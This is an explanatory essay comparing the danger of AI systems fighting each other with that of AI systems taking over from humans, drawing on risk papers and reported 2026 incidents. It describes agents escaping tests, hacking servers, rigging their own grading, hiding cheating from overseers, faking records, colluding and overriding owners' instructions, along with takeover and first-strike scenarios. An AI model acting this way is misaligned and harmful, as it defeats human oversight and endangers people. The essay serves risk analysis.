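# Would AI systems fighting each other endanger humanity more than AI systems turning on humans?

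## What is being compared

Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often contrast two ways it could harm people on a very large scale. In AI conflict, AI systems with opposed goals, either their own or their owners', harm each other or fight over resources, and people could be casualties. In AI takeover, AI systems take control of the world from people against their will. Both dangers come mainly from agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A program that only answers questions has little means of causing either.

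Takeover is better established than war between AI systems in general accounts of AI risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into four categories: malicious use by people, competition to build AI, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue AIs" that escape control. It places takeover under rogue AIs, but treats wars between AI systems as one consequence of competition between states rather than as a separate category. A newspaper explainer from September 2026, The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, likewise covers AI that controls people and AI in the hands of a rogue state or criminals, but not AI systems that fight each other. Not everyone in the dispute agrees that such wars should be treated as a by-product of human rivalry.

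### A war and a takeover in outline

Hendrycks and colleagues tell a short story about AI conflict. Rival militaries find that AI systems make better decisions than officers, so they give the systems more and more of the chain of command. A new weapon shortens the warning before an attack, so each side also lets its systems retaliate without human approval. The commanders know that a malfunction could start a war and would prefer that everyone automate less, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back. Then one system mistakenly detects an attack and strikes immediately. The other side's systems strike back, and the war ends before anyone has worked out how it began. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a flash war, after the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another erased a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes.

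The false alarm in the story has a precedent. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was wrong. The story has no human in his role. People also still suspect attacks when systems fail. After outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration in November 2026, the US Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's guess that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) might be responsible, although he was himself 98 per cent certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, investigations pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

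A takeover could start more quietly. Suppose a company uses several thousand agents to search software for weaknesses, and its training methods have taught them to pursue high scores any way they can. More computers would raise their scores, so the agents break into machines elsewhere and install copies of themselves that restart when deleted. By the time the company notices, the agents are running on hardware it cannot switch off. They spread to the networks that carry payments and electricity, and after that no government can overrule them.

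Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, warned in September 2026 of something like the opening of this scenario. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK reports that he estimated the damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be a disaster, but a much less serious one than people losing control of the world.

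News coverage uses other terms for events less serious than a takeover. The Korea Times says an agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond the task that someone gave it. "Loss of control" is more serious. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel defined it in September 2026 as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In a takeover, the systems must also end up holding the power that people used to hold. The publicly known incidents of 2026 are cases of agents going rogue. A few arguably also involved loss of control, but none was a takeover.

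### Misaligned systems and instrumental goals

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. This need not involve malice. Developers shape a model's behaviour by rewarding some outputs over others, and a model can learn to produce whatever earns the reward instead of what the developers wanted to encourage. The newsletter writer thezvi made this complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He found it very good at pursuing what an AI grader would score highly, prone to stretching the scope of its task, and "pretty misaligned". This is one reviewer's opinion, but it shows how ordinary misalignment can look in a commercial product.

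A stranger case came from OpenAI itself on 18 November. After its context (the working text it acts from) was reset, one of the company's agents wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them. OpenAI's tentative explanation, quoted in Hindustan Times, is that training models to resist prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material a model reads) caused the behaviour. If so, a safety measure produced a new fault, and OpenAI is unsure how.

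Misalignment is more worrying when combined with instrumental goals, which are things that help with almost any other aim, such as getting resources or staying in operation. A system set to prove theorems will prove more of them with more computers, and none after someone switches it off. Power is useful to such a system even if nobody designed it to want power, so Hendrycks and colleagues think seeking power could in some cases be rational for an AI. Sceptics reply that a machine has no interest in its own survival unless somebody builds one in.

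If the sceptics are wrong, instrumental goals could contribute to both dangers. Computers and electricity are useful no matter who owns them now, so a system seeking more of them may come into conflict with people, other AI systems, or both.

AI systems can fight each other without being misaligned. Two perfectly obedient systems serving hostile governments can fight a terrible war because they follow orders. An AI takeover, as defined above, requires systems that act against what their makers and users intended. If a general ordered obedient AI systems to seize a country, the general would end up in charge, so this would be a coup rather than an AI takeover. Completely solving misalignment would therefore remove most of the danger of a takeover but leave much of the danger of AI conflict.

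### Three kinds of rivalry

People who say that "AI rivalry" is dangerous may be talking about any of three things.

They may mean the AI race, in which companies or states compete to build the most capable AI first. For example, TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that President Trump stresses the importance of America beating China in AI. The rivals in this race are human, and no AI system needs to harm another.

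They may mean AI systems fighting as instruments of human rivals. The flash war is an example, and so is much of the cyberwarfare expected in the future. A leak in 2014 revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind to detect and block cyberattacks on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the suggestion that it might one day retaliate without human involvement. Such a program would be acting in its owner's conflict rather than one of its own, and faster than its owner could.

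Or they may mean AI systems fighting for goals of their own. Suppose agents from two companies have escaped control, and both groups need the same data centres. No person ordered that fight or benefits from it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest how systems might become inclined to such fights. If many AI systems compete and people keep copying the successful ones, a process like natural selection could favour selfish traits.

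A rough way to tell the last two apart is to ask whether the systems would stop fighting if their owners made peace. If two governments signed a ceasefire and their AI systems kept fighting, the systems would be pursuing their own goals rather than acting as instruments. Some cases will fall in between. For example, a trading agent might sabotage a competitor's agent to make money for its employer, who wanted the money but would have forbidden the sabotage.

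Evidence about one kind of rivalry often proves little about another. American and Chinese developers are racing each other, but their AI systems might have nothing to fight about once outside their owners' control. Similarly, automated weapons could fight a war without having any aims beyond those of the armies that launched them.

### One dominant AI or several

The number of powerful AI systems affects which of the dangers is possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word singleton for a world with a single decision-maker at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its position. A world government could be a singleton, but a superintelligent AI is a common candidate because a system that could improve its own abilities quickly might outpace every competitor. A single dominant AI would have no equal to fight, so the remaining concern is how it would treat people.

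In a multipolar world, several AI systems, or groups of them, have comparable power. They could go to war with each other, but they could also bargain, and each might hold the others back. A takeover remains possible, either because one system wins or because the systems collude, meaning that they cooperate with each other against the interests of the people they serve. Counting the systems is difficult because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model. Whether the copies amount to one power or thousands depends on whether they share goals and act together.

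Some people who do not expect an AI takeover also fear concentrated control. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers fears of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. He worries about centralized control by humans, and told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger" because people will get nearly all their information through AI.

### What "greater danger" can mean

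LeCun's word "biggest" doesn't specify a measure. One danger can be bigger than another because it is more likely, more deadly, harder to reverse or more neglected, and the ranking can depend on which measure is used.

In an invented example, a war between AI systems has a 20 per cent chance of happening this century and would kill 50 million people, while a takeover has a 1 per cent chance and would kill all 8 billion. The war is twenty times as likely, but multiplying each chance by the deaths gives 80 million expected deaths for the takeover and 10 million for the war. Two people could agree on all these figures and still disagree about which danger is greater, if one compares likelihood and the other compares expected deaths.

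Deaths are also an incomplete measure of loss. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term "existential" for catastrophes that humanity could not recover from, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia. By that standard, a takeover that killed nobody could be existential if people could never regain control of their future, while a war that killed 50 million might not be if the survivors could rebuild.

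How neglected a danger is depends on how much effort goes into it, not on how much harm it could do. One more researcher may do more good by working on a modest danger that almost nobody studies than on a larger one that already has thousands of researchers. Arguing that AI conflict deserves more attention is therefore not the same as claiming that it would kill more people than an AI takeover, although readers often confuse the two.

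The best-known estimates combine the two dangers. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence with present methods, told TVW that the median AI researcher in one survey put the chance that the technology "kills us all" at about 10 per cent. That figure covers every route to extinction, including wars between AI systems.

### How one danger can lead to the other

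A war between AI systems can end in a takeover. Suppose two systems fight over power stations and data centres, and one wins. The people who survive have lost most of their means of defence and depend on the winner for whatever still works, so it may end up ruling them even if it never set out to.

Fear of a rival AI can also cause a takeover that would not otherwise have happened. A system might do well enough with people in charge, but have a rival that is growing faster and may soon be strong enough to destroy it. Seizing the world's computers before the rival can may then seem safer. This is called preventive war, which means attacking a rival now in the expectation that it will be stronger later. A deal might suit both systems better, but private information can prevent one, because neither side can check what the other knows about its own strength or resolve. A commitment problem can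 also prevent a deal, because one side cannot convince the other that it will keep its word later.

Such sequences are hard to classify. If ten million people die in a war that leaves one system in command of everyone else, those deaths could count under AI conflict, AI takeover or both, and anyone who ranks the two has to decide where to count them.

### The field in late 2026

The comparison has become practical because several developers now have systems of similar capability. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and Alibaba released one in the same period. Google had still trailed in late October, when Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that combines many tests into one index of capability, gave Anthropic's best model 58, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. A month later, Republic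 World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* listed Google's new mid-tier model at 61 on the same index. thezvi noted that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led at its maximum setting and that, one setting lower, "everyone is tied at 62". The order also depends on the test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark that covers chip design, cybersecurity and biology, among other fields. Models that anyone can download are further behind. In cybersecurity, the best of them score about as well as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Similar scores do not guarantee similar power, which also depends on how many computers a system can use and what its owners let it access. Still, late 2026 looks more like the start of a multipolar world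 than the approach of a single dominant AI.

Agents from these same developers have also acted outside permitted bounds. In the most serious known case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August, according to The Korea Times. Britain's AI Security Institute caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its own tests, including an attempt to trick a human into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). The research institute Epoch AI reported in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* that agents in an outside safety evaluation probed its website and impersonated its staff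 in October, but reached no private data. Agents used by customers have overstepped too. The security company NewCore counted 31 attempts in five days, all unsuccessful, by two of xAI's agents to get into apps on its employees' accounts, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. One attempt came after the agent's owner had told it four times not to act on its own.

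Observers disagree about how much these episodes reveal about larger dangers. Some point out that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found early signs of relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and The Korea Times quotes it as calling the risk "unusually ambiguous". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in November that significant losses of control were already happening, citing the takeover by OpenAI's agents of a large part of the company's own computing infrastructure, Hindustan Times reported. The two may partly disagree about what counts as a loss of control. Russell is counting a failure inside one company, which later regained control, while the report may be referring to a loss that nobody could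 undo.

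## The case that rival AI systems are the main danger

In the strongest version of this argument, people stop mattering as opponents once AI systems are far more capable than humans. The main threat to a system powerful enough to take over the world would be other systems that could do the same. All of them would need computing power and electricity, and competition would favour those that took the most. They would fight using weapons and networks in the places where people live. People could die in large numbers even if no system was trying to harm them, as villagers do when two armies shell each other.

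Few writers make this whole case. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, comes closest, calling war between AI systems a near certainty in a 2025 post. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, argues that competition would make AI systems aggressive, and Hendrycks (2023) sets out that argument at length in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Both mainly fear what such systems would do to people, so they offer some of the reasoning for this case but do not draw its conclusion. In TomDispatch's *AI Versus AI*, the defence writer Michael Klare imagines superintelligent machines wiping out humanity while fighting each other. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treat a war between AI systems as one of many possible routes to extinction.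 Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argue that researchers have neglected the dangers of AI systems interacting, but they do not claim that these dangers are the largest.

### Why a rival might matter more than people

The writer A. Nobody argues that an AI system too capable for any government to switch off would still have to fear another system like itself. Neither could rely on the other's promise of peace, which is known as the commitment problem, and because the victim of a broken promise would not survive to retaliate, each would have a reason to strike first. Adding more systems doesn't help, because a single one built to destroy its rivals would force all the others to consider attacking first, and some army or company will probably want to build one. In this account, a system would deal with its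 rivals before people, because putting its effort into exterminating people while a rival was still running would expose it to the more dangerous opponent.

The attacking system would first locate the target's processors, power supply and backups, including servers with no network connection. It would then attack them all within seconds, using drones, hacked industrial robots or manipulated people to reach machines it could not access online. Engineers would find that an advanced AI had stopped working for no apparent reason and would start again.

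If war between AI systems looks like that, hardly anyone dies in it. A. Nobody accepts this in the post, arguing that killing every human would take millions of machines on every continent, whereas one well-planned strike might be enough to kill an AI, and people would barely notice. In the post, people die afterwards, when the winning system turns on humans because they could always build another rival. On this argument, the war gives an AI system a motive to turn on humans, but the disaster is the later attack on them.

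The case for striking first is also weaker than it looks. A capable system would keep copies of itself in many places, and A. Nobody admits that an attacker would struggle to find them all. An attacker that missed one would have revealed itself to an enemy with a strong reason to retaliate. The post compares the situation to the spread of nuclear weapons, which states acquired because they feared other states would. Yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for more than 80 years (Garton Ash, 2026, *History of the Present (three weeks ending 23 August 2026)*), so the comparison supports predicting an arms race much better than a first strike. An AI might disarm its rival more reliably than any nuclear power could, particularly if the rival was much weaker, but a much weaker rival would not really be a peer.

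Evidence would be unlikely to settle the matter. A. Nobody suggests watching for advanced AI projects that fail without explanation, but also expects the attacker to disguise its work as an ordinary fault. Such faults are common. The American outages of November 2026 led one official to pass on a theory about superintelligence, but investigators found mundane explanations.

The biggest problem with the argument about peers is that it applies only once people have lost the power to stop AI systems, and by then much of an AI takeover has already happened. As far as anyone knows, people can still shut down every AI system now in use. A system acting to protect itself today would therefore have to guard against its developer before guarding against a competitor's AI.

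### Competition for computing power and energy

Hinton's argument about resources depends on a difference between digital systems and brains. Thousands of copies of one AI model can each study different material and then share what they have learned directly, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly, by teaching. More hardware can run more copies, so it should also speed up learning. In a 2024 lecture at Oxford, Hinton concluded that if superintelligent systems compete, the one that grabs the most resources will become the smartest, according to Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine. Greater intelligence should then help that system get still more hardware, so a small lead could grow into a large one. Hinton expects this competition to reward the most aggressive systems.

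AI systems can compete for resources without disliking each other or caring about each other's goals. One might be designing drugs while another forecasts the weather, but any hour of processor time that one uses is unavailable to the other.

However, AI systems could want the same resources without fighting over them. Supermarkets and hospitals both need electricity, and they buy it. AI systems could likewise buy computing time or pay for new power stations, and a fight might wreck the data centres that both sides wanted.

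Competition for resources can do harm without violence. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome among parties with partly different interests that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else. Wars, lawsuits and overfishing all fit this definition. In one of their examples, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later where to eat. If everyone had such an assistant, restaurants would be fully booked but half empty.

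In a test called GovSim, groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a polluting industry. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and the resources were simulated, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems. Still, the test shows how several agents can ruin something they all depend on when each has a reason to take slightly more.

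In late 2026, companies and governments own practically all of the world's data centres and power stations. A system that wanted more of them would have to take them from people, or trick people into handing them over, well before it met an AI rival with hardware of its own. It might face another AI sooner if the owner had one guarding the servers. The argument about resources therefore gives at least as much reason to expect conflict with people as conflict between AI systems.

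### Selection for systems that take more

Competition could produce a greedy AI system even if no developer built one on purpose. Hinton put this bluntly to Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 book about the quest for superintelligence. Garton Ash quotes Hinton as saying that once evolution of AI "kicks in, we're fucked." Hinton also gave Mallaby a 50 per cent probability of human extinction, but explained that he chose the number because he had no idea how to estimate the real one.

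Fortune (2026) reported Hinton's view that human tribalism comes from competition between warring bands of chimps, which rewarded loyalty to the band and nastiness to everyone else. He thinks the race between AI companies is repeating this process and will produce "things that aren't nice beings towards us", so although the chimps fought each other, he expects the AI systems to harm humans.

Hendrycks's longer argument starts with natural selection. He and his colleagues cite the biologist Richard Lewontin, who held that selection operates wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and multiply at different rates. These conditions don't require genes. AI systems differ because many developers build them for many purposes. They pass on characteristics when developers copy or adapt a design, and the designs that attract more users spread further.

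Hendrycks then asks which designs would spread. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The two agents behave alike most of the time, but occasionally the second makes money by breaking the law when nobody would notice. The second company grows, and others copy its methods. Hendrycks expects agents that deceive people and accumulate power to gain an advantage in the same way. He calls such agents selfish, meaning that they spread their own influence with little regard for people, whether or not they feel anything.

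People would check on the agents less and less, because checking takes time and the agents would seldom seem to need it. Eventually AI systems would design their own successors, and the first designers' intentions would soon have little influence on them. Hendrycks imagines AI systems making changes up to thousands of times an hour, so that millions or even billions of generations could pass within a human lifetime.

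One responsible developer could not prevent this, because less scrupulous developers would build systems that outcompeted its own. Hendrycks considers it highly improbable that a single well-meaning company will discover how to build human-level AI and sell it so cheaply that nobody else has much reason to build their own.

His argument requires copying with variation and little human control over what gets copied. Critics doubt the second condition. *The Selfish Machine* argues that whether a machine would be aggressive depends on whether it really evolved through natural selection, and that people tend to project their own evolved aggression onto machines. Breeders made dogs much friendlier to people than wolves are by choosing which ones had puppies. Customers and regulators could likewise reject AI agents that cheat, but they can reject only the cheating they discover, so they may end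 up selecting for agents that hide it well. Much depends on whether people get better at inspecting AI systems faster than the systems get better at concealment.

One small experiment suggests that competition does not always make agents selfish. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), whose results Hammond and colleagues report, had agents play a repeated game in which each could gain at the group's expense. Later generations inherited successful strategies. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Those on OpenAI's GPT-4 started at around 70 per cent and declined, while those on Google's Gemini often fell below 60 per cent. All three populations faced the same pressure, so the models' initial dispositions made a difference. The experiment covered far fewer generations than Hendrycks has in mind, and a tendency that looks stable over a few generations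 might not last for millions.

A different objection is that very capable systems would not evolve at all. A commenter on *Intelligence or Evolution*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that superintelligent systems would preserve their goals when they copied or improved themselves, so selection would have no variation in goals to work on. The commenter also expects the first sufficiently powerful system to stop people from creating new rivals. But AI systems may not be able to preserve their goals perfectly. OpenAI suspects that safety training caused one of its agents to write scripts for secretly copying email, and AI systems that trained their successors by similar methods might also produce behavior they did not intend.

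Even if selection works as Hendrycks fears, it favours the systems that spread most, and war may be a poor way to spread. A system that pleased its customers and cooperated with other systems could leave more copies than one that kept attacking them. Hendrycks allows for damaging conflicts between AI systems, but he mainly predicts that humans will lose control.

### Weapons under automated command

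Weapons are the most direct way for fighting between AI systems to reach people. If the fighting stayed inside computers, it would hardly concern them. Klare's essay, which also appeared in Truthdig as *The Dangers of Fighting Wars With AI*, describes an American project to connect sensors, AI and weapons across all the armed forces. The Pentagon requested $1.4 billion for it in its 2024 budget. In a test in August 2020, sensors in Arizona tracked simulated enemy forces and sent the data to computers in Washington state, which sent firing instructions back to artillery in Arizona. The sequence supposedly took less than 20 seconds.

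Klare expects such networks to become linked to nuclear command, and thinks Russia and China are probably developing their own. He imagines a clash near Taiwan in which the American system orders heavy bombing of bases in mainland China. Chinese forces attack American bases in return, and the American system responds with tactical nuclear weapons. A false alarm could also start the fighting, as in the flash war that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

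The machines in this scenario fight for the American, Chinese and Russian governments, which decide how much authority to give them. Klare asked Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, about the danger in 2019, and Shanahan said nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated to introduce AI. Hammond and colleagues point to American legislation, introduced in 2023, that would require human oversight of nuclear decisions. Klare calls a war between superintelligent machines more dangerous than machines replacing people in most jobs, but he does not compare it with an AI takeover in which no rival systems fight.

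The war he describes could still kill an enormous number of people, which is a strong reason not to automate armies. His scenario is much weaker evidence that AI systems would start wars for their own purposes.

### Accidents between automated systems

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is the usual example of automated systems doing damage faster than people can respond. Critch and Krueger emphasise that competing firms owned the trading programs involved. A firm could have tested its own program thoroughly without learning how it would behave alongside other firms' programs. They worry that AI able to act in many more areas of life could produce larger surprises of the same kind.

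No program in the crash was trying to destroy another, however. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three types of failure among AI systems. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, systems with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, systems cooperate where people need them to compete, for example by keeping prices high. The report also identifies seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

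- Information asymmetries: one system knows something that another does not.
- Network effects: a small change in one system or connection alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training methods and users' choices reward undesirable behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: systems that adapt to each other create feedback loops.
- Commitment and trust: systems cannot make promises that others believe.
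- Emergent agency: a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: groups of systems create new ways to attack and new weaknesses.

Hammond and colleagues list the Flash Crash under network effects and destabilising dynamics, not under conflict. The crash is evidence that interacting AI systems can be dangerous, but not that they will go to war.

Their driving experiment shows that such accidents can happen without hostility. They trained one language model on American rules for emergency vehicles, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The models failed to clear a path for an ambulance in 2 of 40 simulations before this training and in 31 of 40 afterwards, even though both sets of rules are meant to let it through.

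Accidents like these are the best-supported part of the case, because they have already happened with fairly simple programs. They were also far less severe than extinction. Share prices recovered most of their losses on the day of the Flash Crash, although a power grid failure could do damage that takes longer than a day to repair. Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to help run energy and transport networks, and think many agents will depend on a few similar underlying models. One fault could then affect a large share of the agents at once.

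In a deliberate war, those networks would be targets. A data centre may draw its power from the same grid as hospitals and water pumps, so cutting off a rival's electricity could cut off everyone else's. The attacker would have reasons for restraint, since it needs electricity too and, for now, needs people to repair power lines and make chips. It might try to keep the grid intact if it expected to win quickly, but it would have less reason to if it were losing.

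### An environment that people cannot survive

To kill everyone, a war would probably have to do damage that outlasted the fighting. Critch and Krueger explain how a war between machines could do this. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperature, air pressure and radiation, while machines can already operate under the sea, in space and on Mars. Such a war could therefore change the Earth in ways that people could not survive but that barely affected the combatants. Any particular change may be unlikely, but humans depend on many conditions, and losing any one of them would be enough to kill everyone.

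Critch and Krueger use the word "prepotent" for AI that transforms the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that no group of people could stop. If AI systems fought a war that humanity could not survive, Critch and Krueger would count the systems on both sides as one prepotent technology, even if nobody was responsible for the whole. Developers might not have expected the war. Critch and Krueger suggest that developers could monitor how their systems treat others and recall any that became violent, or that separate "peacekeeping" AI systems could enforce a truce.

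Human fragility is a problem whether or not AI systems are at war. A single AI that ran the world's industry could make the air unbreathable as a side effect of its factories. Critch and Krueger apply their argument to any prepotent AI that nobody has tried to make safe. War would make the problem worse, because a side that took care to protect rivers and farmland might lose to one that did not. But most of the danger comes from machines being powerful and indifferent to people, which they could be without a rival.

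Peace between such machines might not save people either. Critch and Krueger warn that an unexpected coalition of AI systems could also take power away from humanity. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which two AI systems announce that they will govern the world together. The two never fight each other, but people fight over whether to accept them, and a large part of humanity dies. The survivors live pleasantly under the new government until the economy no longer needs them. The AI systems then begin to use them and the rest of the living world as building materials and fuel.

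## The case that AI systems turning on humans are the greater danger

AI systems could take over the world without fighting each other, and peace between them might help them do it. As long as people can switch off, retrain or replace AI systems, a misaligned system has a reason to weaken human control before it deals with rivals. If several such systems existed, they could divide the world's resources on terms that suited all of them. People would have little to offer and no way to check the systems' promises, so the systems would leave them out of the deal. On this view, AI systems would avoid a war with each other because they would lose a great deal in it, but they might lose very little by taking over from people.

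### Victory by numbers

Arguments about AI takeover often assume superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems no more capable than skilled people could also defeat humanity, because there would be so many of them. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Using a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training the first human-level system, in about 2036, takes 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year.

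That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer. Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to behave well until they no longer have to fear people unplugging their servers, much as rebels wait for a real chance of success. Meanwhile they would look for computers they could run on safely. They might recruit people to rent property for them, using threats, tricks or a sincere promise of better treatment once AI is in charge. They might also hijack their own company's data centre and fake the records so that it appeared to be doing its normal work. From such a base they could make money, develop weapons and break into computers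 around the world. By the time governments understood the threat, the base might be strong enough that they would hesitate to attack it.

The Cold Takes essay says much less about why the systems would be on the same side. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that people, "for some weird reason", keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reasons for other essays. He considers the objection that no single system can dominate because many companies and governments will have AI. He answers that this balance doesn't help if the AI systems have different goals from people and are willing to work together, because the outcome then depends on how strong all the AI systems are compared with all the people. A footnote suggests that the systems could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other.

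Karnofsky makes a good case that AI systems could defeat humanity if they were united, but he assumes that they would be. If the 300 million copies belonged to ten mutually hostile groups, people might find allies among them.

He also describes a takeover that needs no agreement between rivals. Suppose people cautiously ran human-level AI on only a tiny share of the world's computers. A single system that escaped could hack into some of the others, copy itself and earn money to rent more, with little competition for those computers. This caution could therefore help the first system that escaped, unless people also made their computers much harder to break into.

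### From cheating on tests to taking over

Paul Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training on people's ratings that made chatbots like ChatGPT possible, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He spoke for himself rather than for OpenAI in three Hinton Lectures, which the AI Safety Foundation organised in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. In the takeover he described, anyone who tried to stop the AI systems, including the American president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He had no quantitative model of the risk and said any number would be a subjective opinion.

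The process Christiano fears starts when some models learn that cheating is the easiest way to get high scores in training. Developers penalise the cheating they catch, but instead of stopping, a model sometimes learns to cheat in ways that are harder to catch. The people checking its work are then an obstacle to high scores. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), Christiano said that such systems would prefer people to be distracted, or to rely on equipment that someone had already hacked.

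Christiano thinks OpenAI's agents went through most of this process in July 2026. In his account, they found that cheating was the quickest way to finish their test and realised that they would lose marks if anyone found out. They broke into Hugging Face to learn more about how OpenAI was assessing them. Within a week they had taken over some of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving themselves high scores. According to the summary published with Christiano's lectures, this fell short of a real takeover attempt mainly because the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control.

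He worries that the same fault could appear in the much more capable systems of 2028. El Diario de Sonora reports that he described AI systems taking control of one company, spreading across the internet, absorbing other companies and recruiting human allies, with each success making the next easier. In this scenario one developer's agents start the takeover, so they don't initially need an agreement with rival AI systems.

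In the second lecture, Christiano explained why such an attempt might succeed. He cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours. The share that AI systems completed acceptably had risen from under 2 per cent to about 40 per cent in a year, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). If progress since 2018 is any guide, he said, billions of AI systems could outperform the best humans at everything within four years. These systems would arrive several years earlier than those Karnofsky assumed and be much more capable. They could hack, manipulate people, create new weapons and commandeer robots. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) also reports why he thinks people would struggle to shut them down. Any company or country that stopped using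 AI would be at a disadvantage against those that continued, and the AI systems could disrupt attempts to agree to stop together.

The weakest step in this account is the one from hijacking a test to taking over the world. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, accepts that a system that has corrupted its own grading has a reason to protect what it has done, first from the company and eventually from everyone else. But he thinks many people will doubt that the process would go so far. The system might collect its reward and stop there, decide that going further was too risky, or get caught while people could still stop it. The July incident is good evidence that agents will seize control of their own grading. It is much weaker evidence about what they would do next, because OpenAI regained control.

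### Why AI systems might combine

According to El Diario de Sonora, Christiano told his audience that humanity had created a "second species", more numerous and more intelligent than people, and that conflict between the two would probably get worse. The comparison puts all AI systems on one side, although members of a species often fight each other, as humans do in wars.

The best reason to expect unity is that many of the systems will be copies. Karnofsky's 300 million workers all come from one trained model. If that model's goal is to change something in the world, such as building as many power stations as possible, it makes no difference to a copy which of them does the building. Each copy can also make a good guess at what the others will do by considering what it would do itself. But if each copy's goal is a high score for itself, their interests compete even though they are identical.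 They might still cooperate when it helps them all. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and divided up the work, according to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

Different companies train their AI systems in similar ways, although the systems are not copies of each other. In a September 2026 statement, Christiano warned that training models by reward could encourage agents to seek power, hide what they are doing and undermine human control. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he was describing the whole industry, not just OpenAI. If Christiano is right, several companies could produce systems with the same fault at about the same time. This would not give the systems a shared goal, and they might still compete for computing power.

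AI systems with conflicting goals might still cooperate against humans, because almost any misaligned system would benefit from people losing the ability to correct it. Their alliance would not have to last. Britain and the United States defeated Germany alongside the Soviet Union in 1945, and within a few years the two sides were preparing to fight each other. AI systems might likewise turn on each other after a takeover, when people would already have lost control.

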